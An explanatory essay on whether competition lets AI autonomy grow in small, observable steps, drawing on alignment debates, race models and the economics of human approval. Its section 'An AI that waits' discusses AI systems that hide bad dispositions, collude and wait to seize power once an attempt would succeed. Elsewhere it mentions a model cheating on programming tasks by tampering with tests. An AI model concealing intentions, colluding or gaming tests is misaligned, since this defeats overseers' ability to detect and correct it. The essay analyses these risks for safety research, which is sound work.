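# Whether competition lets AI autonomy grow in small, observable steps

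## What a gradual ramp is and why it matters

Companies, armed forces and private users increasingly hand work to AI *agents*, systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. Whoever deploys an agent decides how much it may do before a person approves, and which accounts, files and machines it can reach. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think that expanding these permissions gradually would improve safety. A system with bad dispositions should then misbehave noticeably while it can still do only minor harm, and its developers can retrain or withdraw it. Other researchers doubt that a dangerous system would reveal itself so early. The argument also depends on people expanding permissions slowly, which is far from certain when a company or an army that goes slowly may lose to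 one that doesn't.

### The terms, in one example

For example, the owner of a small plumbing firm might give an AI assistant access to her mailbox. For the first month, the assistant reads incoming mail and drafts replies, which she sends herself. Then she lets it send routine replies on its own. In the spring, she connects it to the firm's bank account, and it starts to pay invoices.

*Autonomy* is how much an AI system does without a person approving or directing each action. The assistant's autonomy rose when its owner stopped pressing "send". *Access* is the systems, data, money and tools an AI system can reach. The assistant's access rose when she connected the bank account. A *permission* is a rule about which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. For example, the owner might let the assistant pay any bill under $200 but require it to ask her about the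 rest. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets an agent act in an account or system, such as the token that opens the mailbox.

An assistant's credentials can allow more than its owner permits. If the mailbox token allows sending as well as reading, the assistant could send mail from its first day, and only a rule limited it to drafting. The owner would remember two modest steps, drafting and then sending, but most of the change in access happened on the first day.

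*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. The assistant's developer may have used the same model for months to answer staff mail and edit company code before the plumber could buy it, so her first step can come late in the model's period of use.

*Step size* is how much more harm an AI system could do after a change in its autonomy, access or capability. Letting the assistant pay invoices is a larger step than letting it send mail, because it could then empty the account, whereas the worst outcome of sending mail is probably a false or insulting message to a customer. The definition includes capability because the vendor may swap in a stronger model overnight, which can be a large step even though the owner has changed nothing. The *observation period* is the time between steps, when people can watch the system's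 behaviour and fix problems. A *gradual ramp* is growth of autonomy and access in steps that are small, observed, and far enough apart to learn from.

### The case for small steps

A comment thread contains a short version of the argument and of the main doubt about it. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It listed more than forty numbered points on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. One point was that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because once a system is intelligent enough to be dangerous, a failure kills everybody and nobody can try again. In several others, he assumed that somebody would have to use such a system for a "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

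John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered in the comments that this picture skips the sensible and much safer approach, which is to deploy AI iteratively and raise the stakes, time horizons and autonomy a little each time. The reasoning depends on generalization, which is whether behaviour trained in one range of situations carries over to others. The more the new situations differ from the old ones, the less anyone knows about whether it will. A pivotal act would differ greatly from anything the model was trained on, while an assistant that has sent ten thousand routine emails and now gets to send slightly less routine ones is doing something close to what it has done before. Schulman added that the current agent can help people supervise its successor before the successor receives any power.

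He also had some evidence that generalizing over short distances is manageable. A few thousand examples of instruction-following had been enough to improve the behaviour of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, across a wide range of language tasks. InstructGPT wrote text and could do little else, so this evidence supports the claim about generalization better than it supports any claim about agents that control bank accounts.

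In the most useful reply, a commenter who writes as Vaniver granted that gradual deployment is safer than handing a model something unprecedented and high-stakes. But Vaniver questioned whether the safer course is "practically available to us", and was much more worried about worlds where it isn't. A blunter reply in the thread asked what anyone would do in this nice iterated fashion before a rival laboratory destroyed the world six months later. Schulman proposed doing alignment and safety research and setting up regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. Those are reasonable things to do with six months, but they don't explain why the rival would wait. Yudkowsky had included this pressure in his list as a time limit: two years after the leading actor can build a world-destroying system, five others can too. Formal models of AI races deal with the same trade-off between speed and care.

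Schulman and Vaniver agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither disputed that small steps are better than large ones. They disagreed about whether developers could take small steps with competitors close behind.

### Leaps without a second try

Even if people take small steps, there may be a limit to how much those steps help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an August 2025 essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, divides the situations an AI can face into two classes. On *safe inputs* the AI can misbehave without causing a catastrophe, so developers can train and test on them. On *dangerous inputs* the AI has a real option to go rogue and succeed, and developers depend on it to reject that option. They can't test directly whether it will, because the test itself would risk a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

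The first move from safe to dangerous inputs is his version of the first critical try. Each later move to a new kind of dangerous input is a separate try that also allows no second attempt. But success on the first helps with the rest, because it is evidence that the method works and because the AI that developers have made safe can do useful work on the next one.

Carlsmith does not think such a leap is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing there first. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

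A gradual ramp makes the leap of trust smaller but doesn't remove it, because at some point people stop relying on what the AI is unable to do and start relying on what it chooses to do. Two of the complications in Carlsmith's essay are especially serious here. First, as AI systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test them in, unless developers get equally better at restricting what the systems can do. A system good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most existing security, so developers could lose the option of starting with small, safe steps just when they most want it. Second, some behaviour takes a long time to observe. If a task needs many calendar months to finish and evaluate, developers will get few samples of it. Someone who gives an agent year-long projects, for example, will see how it handles one only about once a year.

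Josh Clymer makes the most hopeful case for small steps in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He imagines that developers train agents on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months, and can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They then ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with twenty-four-month tasks. Each system builds the next, first for harder research and later for work such as leadership and diplomacy, so none has to align a successor vastly smarter than itself.

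Clymer argues that dividing one enormous shift into smaller ones does more than hide the problem. The work going into oversight grows along with the capability that needs overseeing, so no generation faces an extreme change. An early system might be able to seize power, but only by disobeying instructions on a research task much like the ones it trained on. He contrasts this with putting AI systems in charge of an autonomous military and telling them to "do what you think is best". Nothing in their training would have resembled that situation, and Clymer says we could not be very confident that they would still follow instructions.

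In the military case, one decision about access is enough to move a model from well-tested conditions to conditions nobody has tested, without any leap in intelligence. A government in an arms race might make that decision in an afternoon.

The chain has weak points, which commenters under the post pointed out. One objected that this kind of oversight needs a capable overseer, which the plan is supposed to produce. The same critic noted that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Software can check whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI will make it follow instructions more reliably. Clymer answered that people only have to align the first system in the chain, which needn't be much smarter than they are. He concedes that agents may already be misaligned by the time they can do hard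 research. His plan also relies on automated AI research, most of which happens in internal deployment, where outsiders see the least.

### What makes a ramp informative

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, another LessWrong essay, starts from the claim that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI alignment, and that we should worry about the worlds where it fails. The loop needs three things to work as AI systems gain autonomy and access.

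The steps have to be small enough that if an AI's bad disposition first shows after one of them, people can absorb the harm. A plumber who lets an AI go straight from drafting emails to fully controlling her firm's bank account may discover its bad disposition only when it ruins the firm.

Nobody learns anything from a log of two thousand sent messages unless someone reads it and can tell a good action from a bad one. Carlsmith counts the difficulty of telling them apart among the main obstacles to safe motivations, since developers may reward a model for lying because they can't detect the lie.

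People also need time to react before the next step. Suppose the assistant pays a few invoices to the wrong supplier in the first week of March, and the owner finds out from the bank statement at the end of the month. If she doubled its spending limit on the fifteenth, she did so before she knew about the mistake. The time between steps also has to cover the repair, because retraining a model, or rebuilding an office routine that depends on it, can take longer than spotting the fault.

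Some arithmetic shows why the number of observed steps matters. The figures are an illustration and come from no measurement. Suppose an AI system has a bad disposition, and each step has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays hidden through ten steps is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 35%. So the chance that at least one step exposes it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

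With two steps, the chance is 1 − 0.9^2 = 0.19, or 19%.

A big step might reveal more than a small one. If each of the two big steps gave observers as much to look at as five small ones, each would have a 41% chance of exposing the disposition, and the two together would reach the same 65%. The ten-step ramp would still allow the problem to be discovered earlier and with less damage, because it has a 27% chance of exposing it within the first three steps, when the system has little access. On the two-step path, the AI already has half of its eventual access before observers learn anything.

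If observers recognise only half of the warning signs, the chance of exposing the disposition falls from 10% to 5% per step, and from about 65% to about 40% over ten steps. If they recognise all of them but the next step always comes before anyone can respond, the chance over ten steps is still about 65%, but exposing the disposition does little good.

The calculation also assumes that the chances are independent. Ten steps that all test the same thing, such as ten increases in the spending limit with the same suppliers and the same kind of invoice, may reveal little more than one. And it assumes that the AI does not choose when to misbehave.

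### An AI that waits

That last assumption is the most disputed. An AI system's abilities to take power, to deceive people, and to judge whether an attempt to take power would succeed might all improve smoothly. But if the system becomes good at deception and judging its chances before it is able to take power, it will hold back until an attempt would work, and the first attempt anyone sees will succeed. Alignment researchers have compared this to a mutiny. Discontent may grow steadily for weeks, but sailors who mean to seize the ship keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so what the captain sees stays reassuring until just before the mutiny.

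In the arithmetic above, an AI of this kind reduces the chance of exposure in the first nine steps to nearly zero. Any remaining chance falls on the tenth, when the stakes are highest. The ramp may even provide the opportunity the AI is waiting for. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong defence of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, says that even a system that is only somewhat powerful is dangerous if it has enough strategic awareness to manoeuvre into more power without getting caught. The post adds that this is particularly easy if people simply keep deploying AI systems as they scale them up.

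The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), finds this story unlikely. He notes that capabilities have so far grown continuously, if exponentially, and expects accidents of increasing size well before any system could cause the worst harm. One of the book's authors replied that continuity doesn't help, because people can learn from their failures only until they reach the point where a failure kills them, and even a smooth transition past that point requires methods that work on both sides of it.

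Supplementary material to the book, which a commenter quoted in the same discussion, makes the point with a co-worker also named Bob. Before making Bob dictator of the country, you could try him out as mock dictator of your town. This is a poor test because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and take the job away, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament.

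Barak extended the comparison to many generations of Bob, each doing real work, first as an intern, then as a junior employee, a manager of other Bobs, and perhaps the mayor of a town and later the governor of a province. For the plot to succeed, every generation would have to seem perfectly helpful and hide its intentions without fail, while still failing at plenty of other tasks. An early model would also have to care so much about takeover, and identify so closely with models not yet built, that it would "lie in wait" for a later generation to act. Barak could imagine humanity having many chances and missing them all, but he found it hard to imagine it having only one.

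This is a good argument against perfect concealment across the whole ramp, but a weaker one against concealment that begins partway up. Another commenter asked Barak to suppose that scheming AIs, meaning those that pursue hidden goals while pretending to cooperate, are decently allied with one another. The scenario also assumes that they can reliably avoid detection above some level of capability, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the clumsy schemers below the first level, but would need methods that work up to the second. The clumsy schemers might also be poor models of the more capable ones, precisely because researchers can catch them.

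There are some reasons to expect earlier exposure. A participant who otherwise sided with the book noted that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might still try, because it expects more powerful AIs to follow and sees this as its best opportunity. Rapid releases of new models would strengthen that motive. Others in the discussion thought that the failures were already visible and that developers were patching them one by one without fixing the cause. If they are right, the AI hardly needs to wait for a better opportunity.

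The value of the ramp depends heavily on how early AI systems can reliably conceal bad dispositions, and none of these positions rests on a measurement of that. Small observed steps should work roughly as the arithmetic suggests when the bad dispositions are careless or clumsy, but if a system can hide them and wait, the steps mostly limit what it can reach in the meantime.

### Capabilities that arrive in lumps

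A ramp can also fail without deceit if capability jumps between one step and the next. In the 2022 thread, Vaniver distinguished smooth capabilities, such as how large a times table someone has memorised, from lumpy ones, such as whether someone sees the axioms behind arithmetic. A neural network with room both to memorise products and to implement a multiplication procedure would probably memorise more answers for a while during training, then find the procedure and suddenly multiply far more pairs of numbers correctly. Schulman hoped that each agent would help to oversee the next, but Vaniver doubted that a system with a smaller times table could supervise one with a bigger table.

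Developers' plans can depend on sudden jumps being rare. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies the absence of abrupt phase changes as a core assumption of OpenAI's approach.

Schulman accepted that capabilities sometimes emerge abruptly and unexpectedly. His reply was that developers have other things they can raise slowly. They can increase bit by bit the amount of work an AI does without close supervision. They can also limit how far a new model's behaviour departs from that of a model they already know to be safe, using a measure called KL-divergence. For a given situation, it takes each possible action *a* and adds up

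new(*a*) × ln[new(*a*) / safe(*a*)],

where new(*a*) and safe(*a*) are the probabilities with which the two models choose that action. If the models behave identically the sum is zero, and it grows as they diverge.

Vaniver objected that such a budget protects against random drift but not against an optimizer, because the danger can lie in a small part of the overall behaviour. For example, a new model might match the safe one in all but one in a million situations, and in that one always take an action that the safe model would take one time in a thousand. The divergence there is ln(1000), about 6.9, but averaged over all situations it is about 0.000007. The two models are nearly the same by that measure, but the step between them is enormous if the rare situation is one in which the AI could empty every account it manages.

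Schulman's other suggestion holds up better. A developer who can't predict what a new model will be able to do can still leave its permissions and credentials unchanged until somebody has watched it work. This keeps the model from gaining new access on the same day it gains new capabilities, provided the developer can keep customers waiting while a competitor's model is already on sale. The step still carries risk, because a model that has suddenly become good at finding software flaws can do more damage with the same email access.

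## How commercial rivalry changes the size and timing of steps

A developer that leaves a new model's permissions unchanged until somebody has watched it work gives its rivals time to catch up. Competition can increase or decrease both the size of each step and the time between steps. A company afraid of losing customers might ship every small improvement the week it is ready, so each step is small but there is little time to observe it. Or it might hold a model back until it clearly beats everything on the market, then release it with all its tools connected, which is one large step after a long wait.

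Two companies can improve their models at the same pace and run quite different risks. Suppose each raises its models' scores on a capability test by 12 points a year. One releases a model that scores one point higher every month, and the other releases a model that scores six points higher every six months. If a fault takes ten weeks to find and fix, the monthly company will have released two more models before its fix is ready. The half-yearly company will have released none, but its faulty model will have added six times as much new capability as a monthly release.

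### A race with a single decision

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

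A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

Take teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has now added *ε* to the chance of disaster, an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

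*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability *x*, the answer becomes *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take more risk than strong ones, but the most capable team still wins.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own to *s* − Δ to draw level, and would then succeed with that probability. If it stays put, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*) from the leader's success. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The leader's precautions therefore shrink with its lead, from full precautions when it is far ahead to almost none when it is barely ahead.

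With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk, as most people would guess. More knowledge usually raises it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But with *µ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, two teams face a lower risk when they know everything (42%) than when each knows only its own capability (56%). Extra rivals can also lower the risk slightly when capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a bigger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *µ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams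 to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The model's safety variable, *s*, does not separate step size from observation time, which limits its use for studying a gradual ramp. A team could save time by giving its AI access that nobody has tested, which makes the step larger, or by testing for two weeks instead of ten, which shortens the observation period. Both count as less safety in the model.

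### When rivals can answer each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that self-interested firms can sometimes restrain each other, and that knowledge of rivals helps them do so. In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and its likelihood can grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

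Each firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. Whether the firms race or hold back depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous racing is. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium but a permanent race is not. Both are possible between these thresholds.

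In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the bounds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would earn more if they both kept pace with the safety threshold, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. If the rival never slows, a leader that slows until the rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profits. Racing from the start earns it 0.3448, so slowing first would reduce its earnings by less than 2%, which is still enough to rule out that choice.

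Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. In the middle range of hazard, restraint may then last only if the delay is short enough. A firm can race unseen for the whole delay. If safety advances at half the top speed, a six-month delay lets the firm build a lead equal to three months of work at top speed before anyone notices.

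The two models differ on the effect of knowing a rival's progress, mainly because competitors can react to each other only in the later one. In the 2013 model, teams decide once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. In the 2026 model, firms decide continually, and each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. Firms in the later model also have reasons to wait, since safety improves during a pause and the firm in second place keeps earning. Real companies resemble the later model more closely, because they respond to each other's releases and none has won outright. But they see little of each other's internal AI systems, and cooperation in the 2026 model is most fragile under that condition.

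Neither model includes the number of steps, so they can't be used to predict whether a race produces ten small releases or two large ones. In the earlier model each team makes a single leap, and in the later one capability rises smoothly. Other models do have rounds. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose between a safe option and a faster, unsafe one in each of *W* rounds. However, *W* is fixed in advance, so rivalry can change how fast teams get through the rounds but not how many there are.

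Falling behind seems to have driven people playing a similar game to make unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participants were individuals in a laboratory, and a company with lawyers and a board may behave differently.

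### Ten equal steps in an accelerating race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two dangers. Using a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it is in use. Training a stronger one carries a separate danger, which depends on how much capability the developer gains. Dividing that gain into smaller steps does not by itself reduce the danger from training, because the steps add up to the same total. That danger falls only as safety research accumulates, so in Gan's model small steps help only if time passes between them.

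In Gan's baseline, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how fast or dangerous the real race is. Progress accelerates because better models speed up research. If the distance is divided into ten equal steps of capability, Gan's equations imply that the first takes about six months and the last about ten days. Under this calibration, three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the second half of the distance, which takes only the final three months.

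A rule binding all three companies would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The period lasts about 28 months with two companies racing and under 15 with four. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly.

Companies in the model also use part of any safety gain to go faster. When Gan makes safety research a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the racing companies kept the same pace. But they put more into capability research, so it falls only to 66%.

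### Shipping early and often

Rivalry plausibly keeps steps small. A finished model earns nothing until it is released, and a competitor may release something better next month. Early customers also find faults that testers missed. A company under this pressure releases each improvement while the difference from the previous model is still modest, whereas a monopolist could wait three years and release a much larger improvement.

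OpenAI treats gradual release as a safety method, which it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world, AGI arrives at a single moment, so developers can only practise for that moment and should treat today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to require. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it at first declined to release its language model GPT-2. In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

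OpenAI now holds the second view, under which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". This belief is convenient for a company that sells deployments, though that doesn't make it false. But in the same document, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and says it may restrict some future systems to trusted users or constrained settings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company applied this view internally. Limited use of a new model revealed problems that its tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, made repairs, and restored limited access.

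Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the doctrine as soon as it appeared, accusing the company of rewriting its own history (Fortune, 2025). He thought the post pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, the observation period ends by default, even if observers have not finished their work.

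The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, criticised the word "continuous". Progress can be continuous in the sense that it follows a predictable trend, but MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that predictability is not reassuring if the predicted outcome is "insane". OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. Progress can follow a smooth curve and still take a big step every two weeks if the curve is steep enough.

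Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for now, provided that developers also use it to find out when to stop. He would let a company move more aggressively when it keeps control of the model, because it can still shut the model down. OpenAI cites ChatGPT as a release that some people saw as a chance to learn, but he thinks its main effect was to start a race by drawing money and attention into the field. If he is right, a release that taught OpenAI a good deal about one step also left less time to observe later ones, both at OpenAI and at other companies.

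Releases that follow one another quickly can still be large steps. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which at first ran on GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz counts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the OpenAI releases that felt like discontinuous progress, along with GPT-3, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research.

Frequent releases also make it hard to learn from one model before the next arrives. If a new model came out every two weeks, a customer who needs a month to notice that an agent mishandles month-end accounts would be using a different model by then.

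### Less time to look

The opposing argument is that frequent releases are themselves the problem. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. One of her premises was that AI companies would be "racing forward", training the most powerful models they could without pausing before those models became able to defeat humanity. She offered this as an assumption for a scenario, not as a finding.

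In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which similarly said that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. John Schulman, who had recommended raising the stakes gradually in his 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky, signed it and wrote that coordination mechanisms might be needed, which he had left out of his 2022 answer.

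In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He also forecast that the next few years would probably bring further capability jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" (quoted by skybrian in *An alien mind*, a post on the discussion site Tildes). Pachocki saw a reason to keep training quickly, the need for AI that can defend against other AI, but he warned against letting that need become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

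Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he considered both companies irresponsible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported him but said Anthropic was trying its best. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

These people meant slightly different things by being unable to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, his commentary on the essay, reads Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling alone if necessary, but that this won't be enough without international coordination. That claim is about how little one company's restraint achieves, and Gan's model supports it. The July statement is about the pressure on a company not to slow down, because of what it would lose by doing so.

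Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in a week later with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three measures. He committed Anthropic to only one of them without waiting for other companies: giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the speed of progress would need other companies to take part, and some kinds of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. A company can let evaluators observe each step without its rivals' cooperation, but if it lengthens the time between steps alone, it gives a rival more time. The evaluators could still help slow the pace indirectly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outsiders who report on internal progress would reveal a rival's acceleration sooner, and so make joint restraint easier to keep up.

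Such statements may be self-serving, but some evidence suggests they are sincere. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed suits a leading company much better than a limit on its own. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. "We cannot slow down alone" is also a comfortable belief for anyone who would rather not slow down. But Coxon gave up a job to make the point, and over a thousand employees called for tools that could slow down their own employers, which does not look like ordinary marketing.

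Rivalry may even lengthen observation periods in some cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model, which he announced in November 2026, suggests that a leading company can slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts.

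### Lead time as a budget

*Lead time* is how far ahead of its nearest rival a developer is, measured in time. The developer can use that time to observe its system. Suppose it is 90 days ahead and plans five more steps. If it divides the lead evenly, it can observe each step for 18 extra days. If it is only three weeks ahead, it can observe each step for about four extra days.

The difference matters because faults take the same time to appear and to repair however close the competition is. If a fault takes a week of ordinary use to appear and ten days to fix, the developer can fix it before the next step when steps are 18 days apart. When they are four days apart, the developer takes the next step before it knows anything is wrong.

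A developer with a fixed lead has to choose between taking smaller steps and observing each one for longer, unless smaller steps also need less observation. The developer with a 90-day lead, for example, has 18 days for each of five steps but only nine for each of ten. It could also divide the time unevenly, with a week for each of the first four steps and 62 days for the fifth, when the system may for the first time be able to do something catastrophic. That is probably the better plan, provided the developer can tell in advance which step that will be. But after the fifth step its rival would have caught up, and it would have no lead left for a sixth.

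In Gan's model, a developer that uses up its lead lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize. A company a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance, compared with a third when all three are level. By the same formula, a 90-day lead adds about five percentage points, which a developer loses if it uses all 90 days for observation. Both estimates depend on how strongly the market rewards arriving first, and Gan set that strength so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumes.

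It also matters whether the nearest rival publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once one of these matches the leader's model, nobody can withdraw the capability, because a developer can't recall files that people have downloaded. The leader therefore has only until then to study the capability while somebody can still switch it off.

No developer can measure its lead from public test scores, because they leave out unreleased models. In September, only days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful unreleased model, Axios reported. A company therefore has to guess how many days ahead of its rivals it is, and it has commercial reasons to guess low.

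## Why removing human approval can pay suddenly

Businesses that use agents compete on speed too. An accounting firm whose agent reconciles clients' books can have an employee approve every entry, or it can let the agent post entries alone. Approval means paying someone to read each request and making the agent wait for an answer, but it also prevents some losses. This trade-off can shift abruptly as agents improve, which is one reason their autonomy may not grow in small steps.

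### What one approval is worth

For a single action, the firm saves money by dropping approval when

*c* > *p* × *r* × *L*.

Here *c* is the cost of one approval, *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, and *L* is the loss when a harmful action goes through.

Suppose an employee approves each entry an AI model makes, and each approval takes a minute and costs the firm $1. One entry in 400 contains a mistake that would cost $600, and the employee catches 90% of these mistakes. Each approval then prevents an average loss of $1.35, so it is worth keeping. If a better model makes the same mistake only once in 1,000 entries, each approval prevents an average loss of 54 cents. The break-even point is one mistake in 540 entries. Improvements short of that point give the firm no reason to change anything, but a slightly better model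 that passes it makes approval cost more than it saves for every entry of that kind at once.

Careless reviewing can also make it profitable to remove human approval. People who face many requests tend to accept them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. If the employee catches only half of the mistakes, each approval prevents 75 cents of losses even with the older, worse model. Dropping the reviews is cheaper for the firm than trying to improve them.

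The firm also has to estimate *p*, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 1,000 entries without a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level. The firm would need about 1,600 clean entries to be equally confident that it had passed the break-even point. For a mistake that would cost $5 million, it would need more than 13 million, so in practice it has to guess. Approvals also supply much of the evidence about how the agent behaves, and the condition doesn't count that benefit.

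### The last check holds up the most work

An agent waiting for approval could be doing other work, and the faster the agent is, the more work it forgoes. For example, a task might have 100 actions, each of which needs one minute of a reviewer's time. A slow agent might take one minute per action, and a fast agent six seconds.

| Approvals per task | Slow agent: minutes per task | Fast agent: minutes per task | Fast agent: tasks in eight hours |
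|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 110 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 150 | 60 | 8 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 48 |

Dropping every approval makes the work twice as fast with the slow agent and eleven times as fast with the fast one. Most of the fast agent's gain comes at the end. Dropping the first 50 approvals makes it 1.8 times as productive, and dropping the other 50 multiplies its productivity by a further six. Both halves save the same 50 minutes of wages, but the second raises productivity more because 50 minutes is most of a 60-minute task and less than half of a 110-minute one.

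A careful firm would first remove the approvals that matter least, such as those for reading files, and leave the ones for payments until last. But the approvals for its riskiest actions are also the ones that hold up the most work. Even one remaining approval limits the agent to office hours, whereas with none it could finish 144 tasks in 24 hours. A competitor that has removed all its approvals can promise a client to finish in ten minutes a task that takes the careful firm an hour.

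The calculation assumes that the agent sits idle while it waits for one reviewer, and that the firm has enough work to fill the time saved. A firm with four tasks a day gains little from being able to do 48. But if the agent can switch to another task while it waits, ten reviewers could keep it busy all day. Dropping all approvals would then save ten people's wages but produce no extra work. Each approval dropped would save the same amount, so removing the last one would bring no sudden gain.

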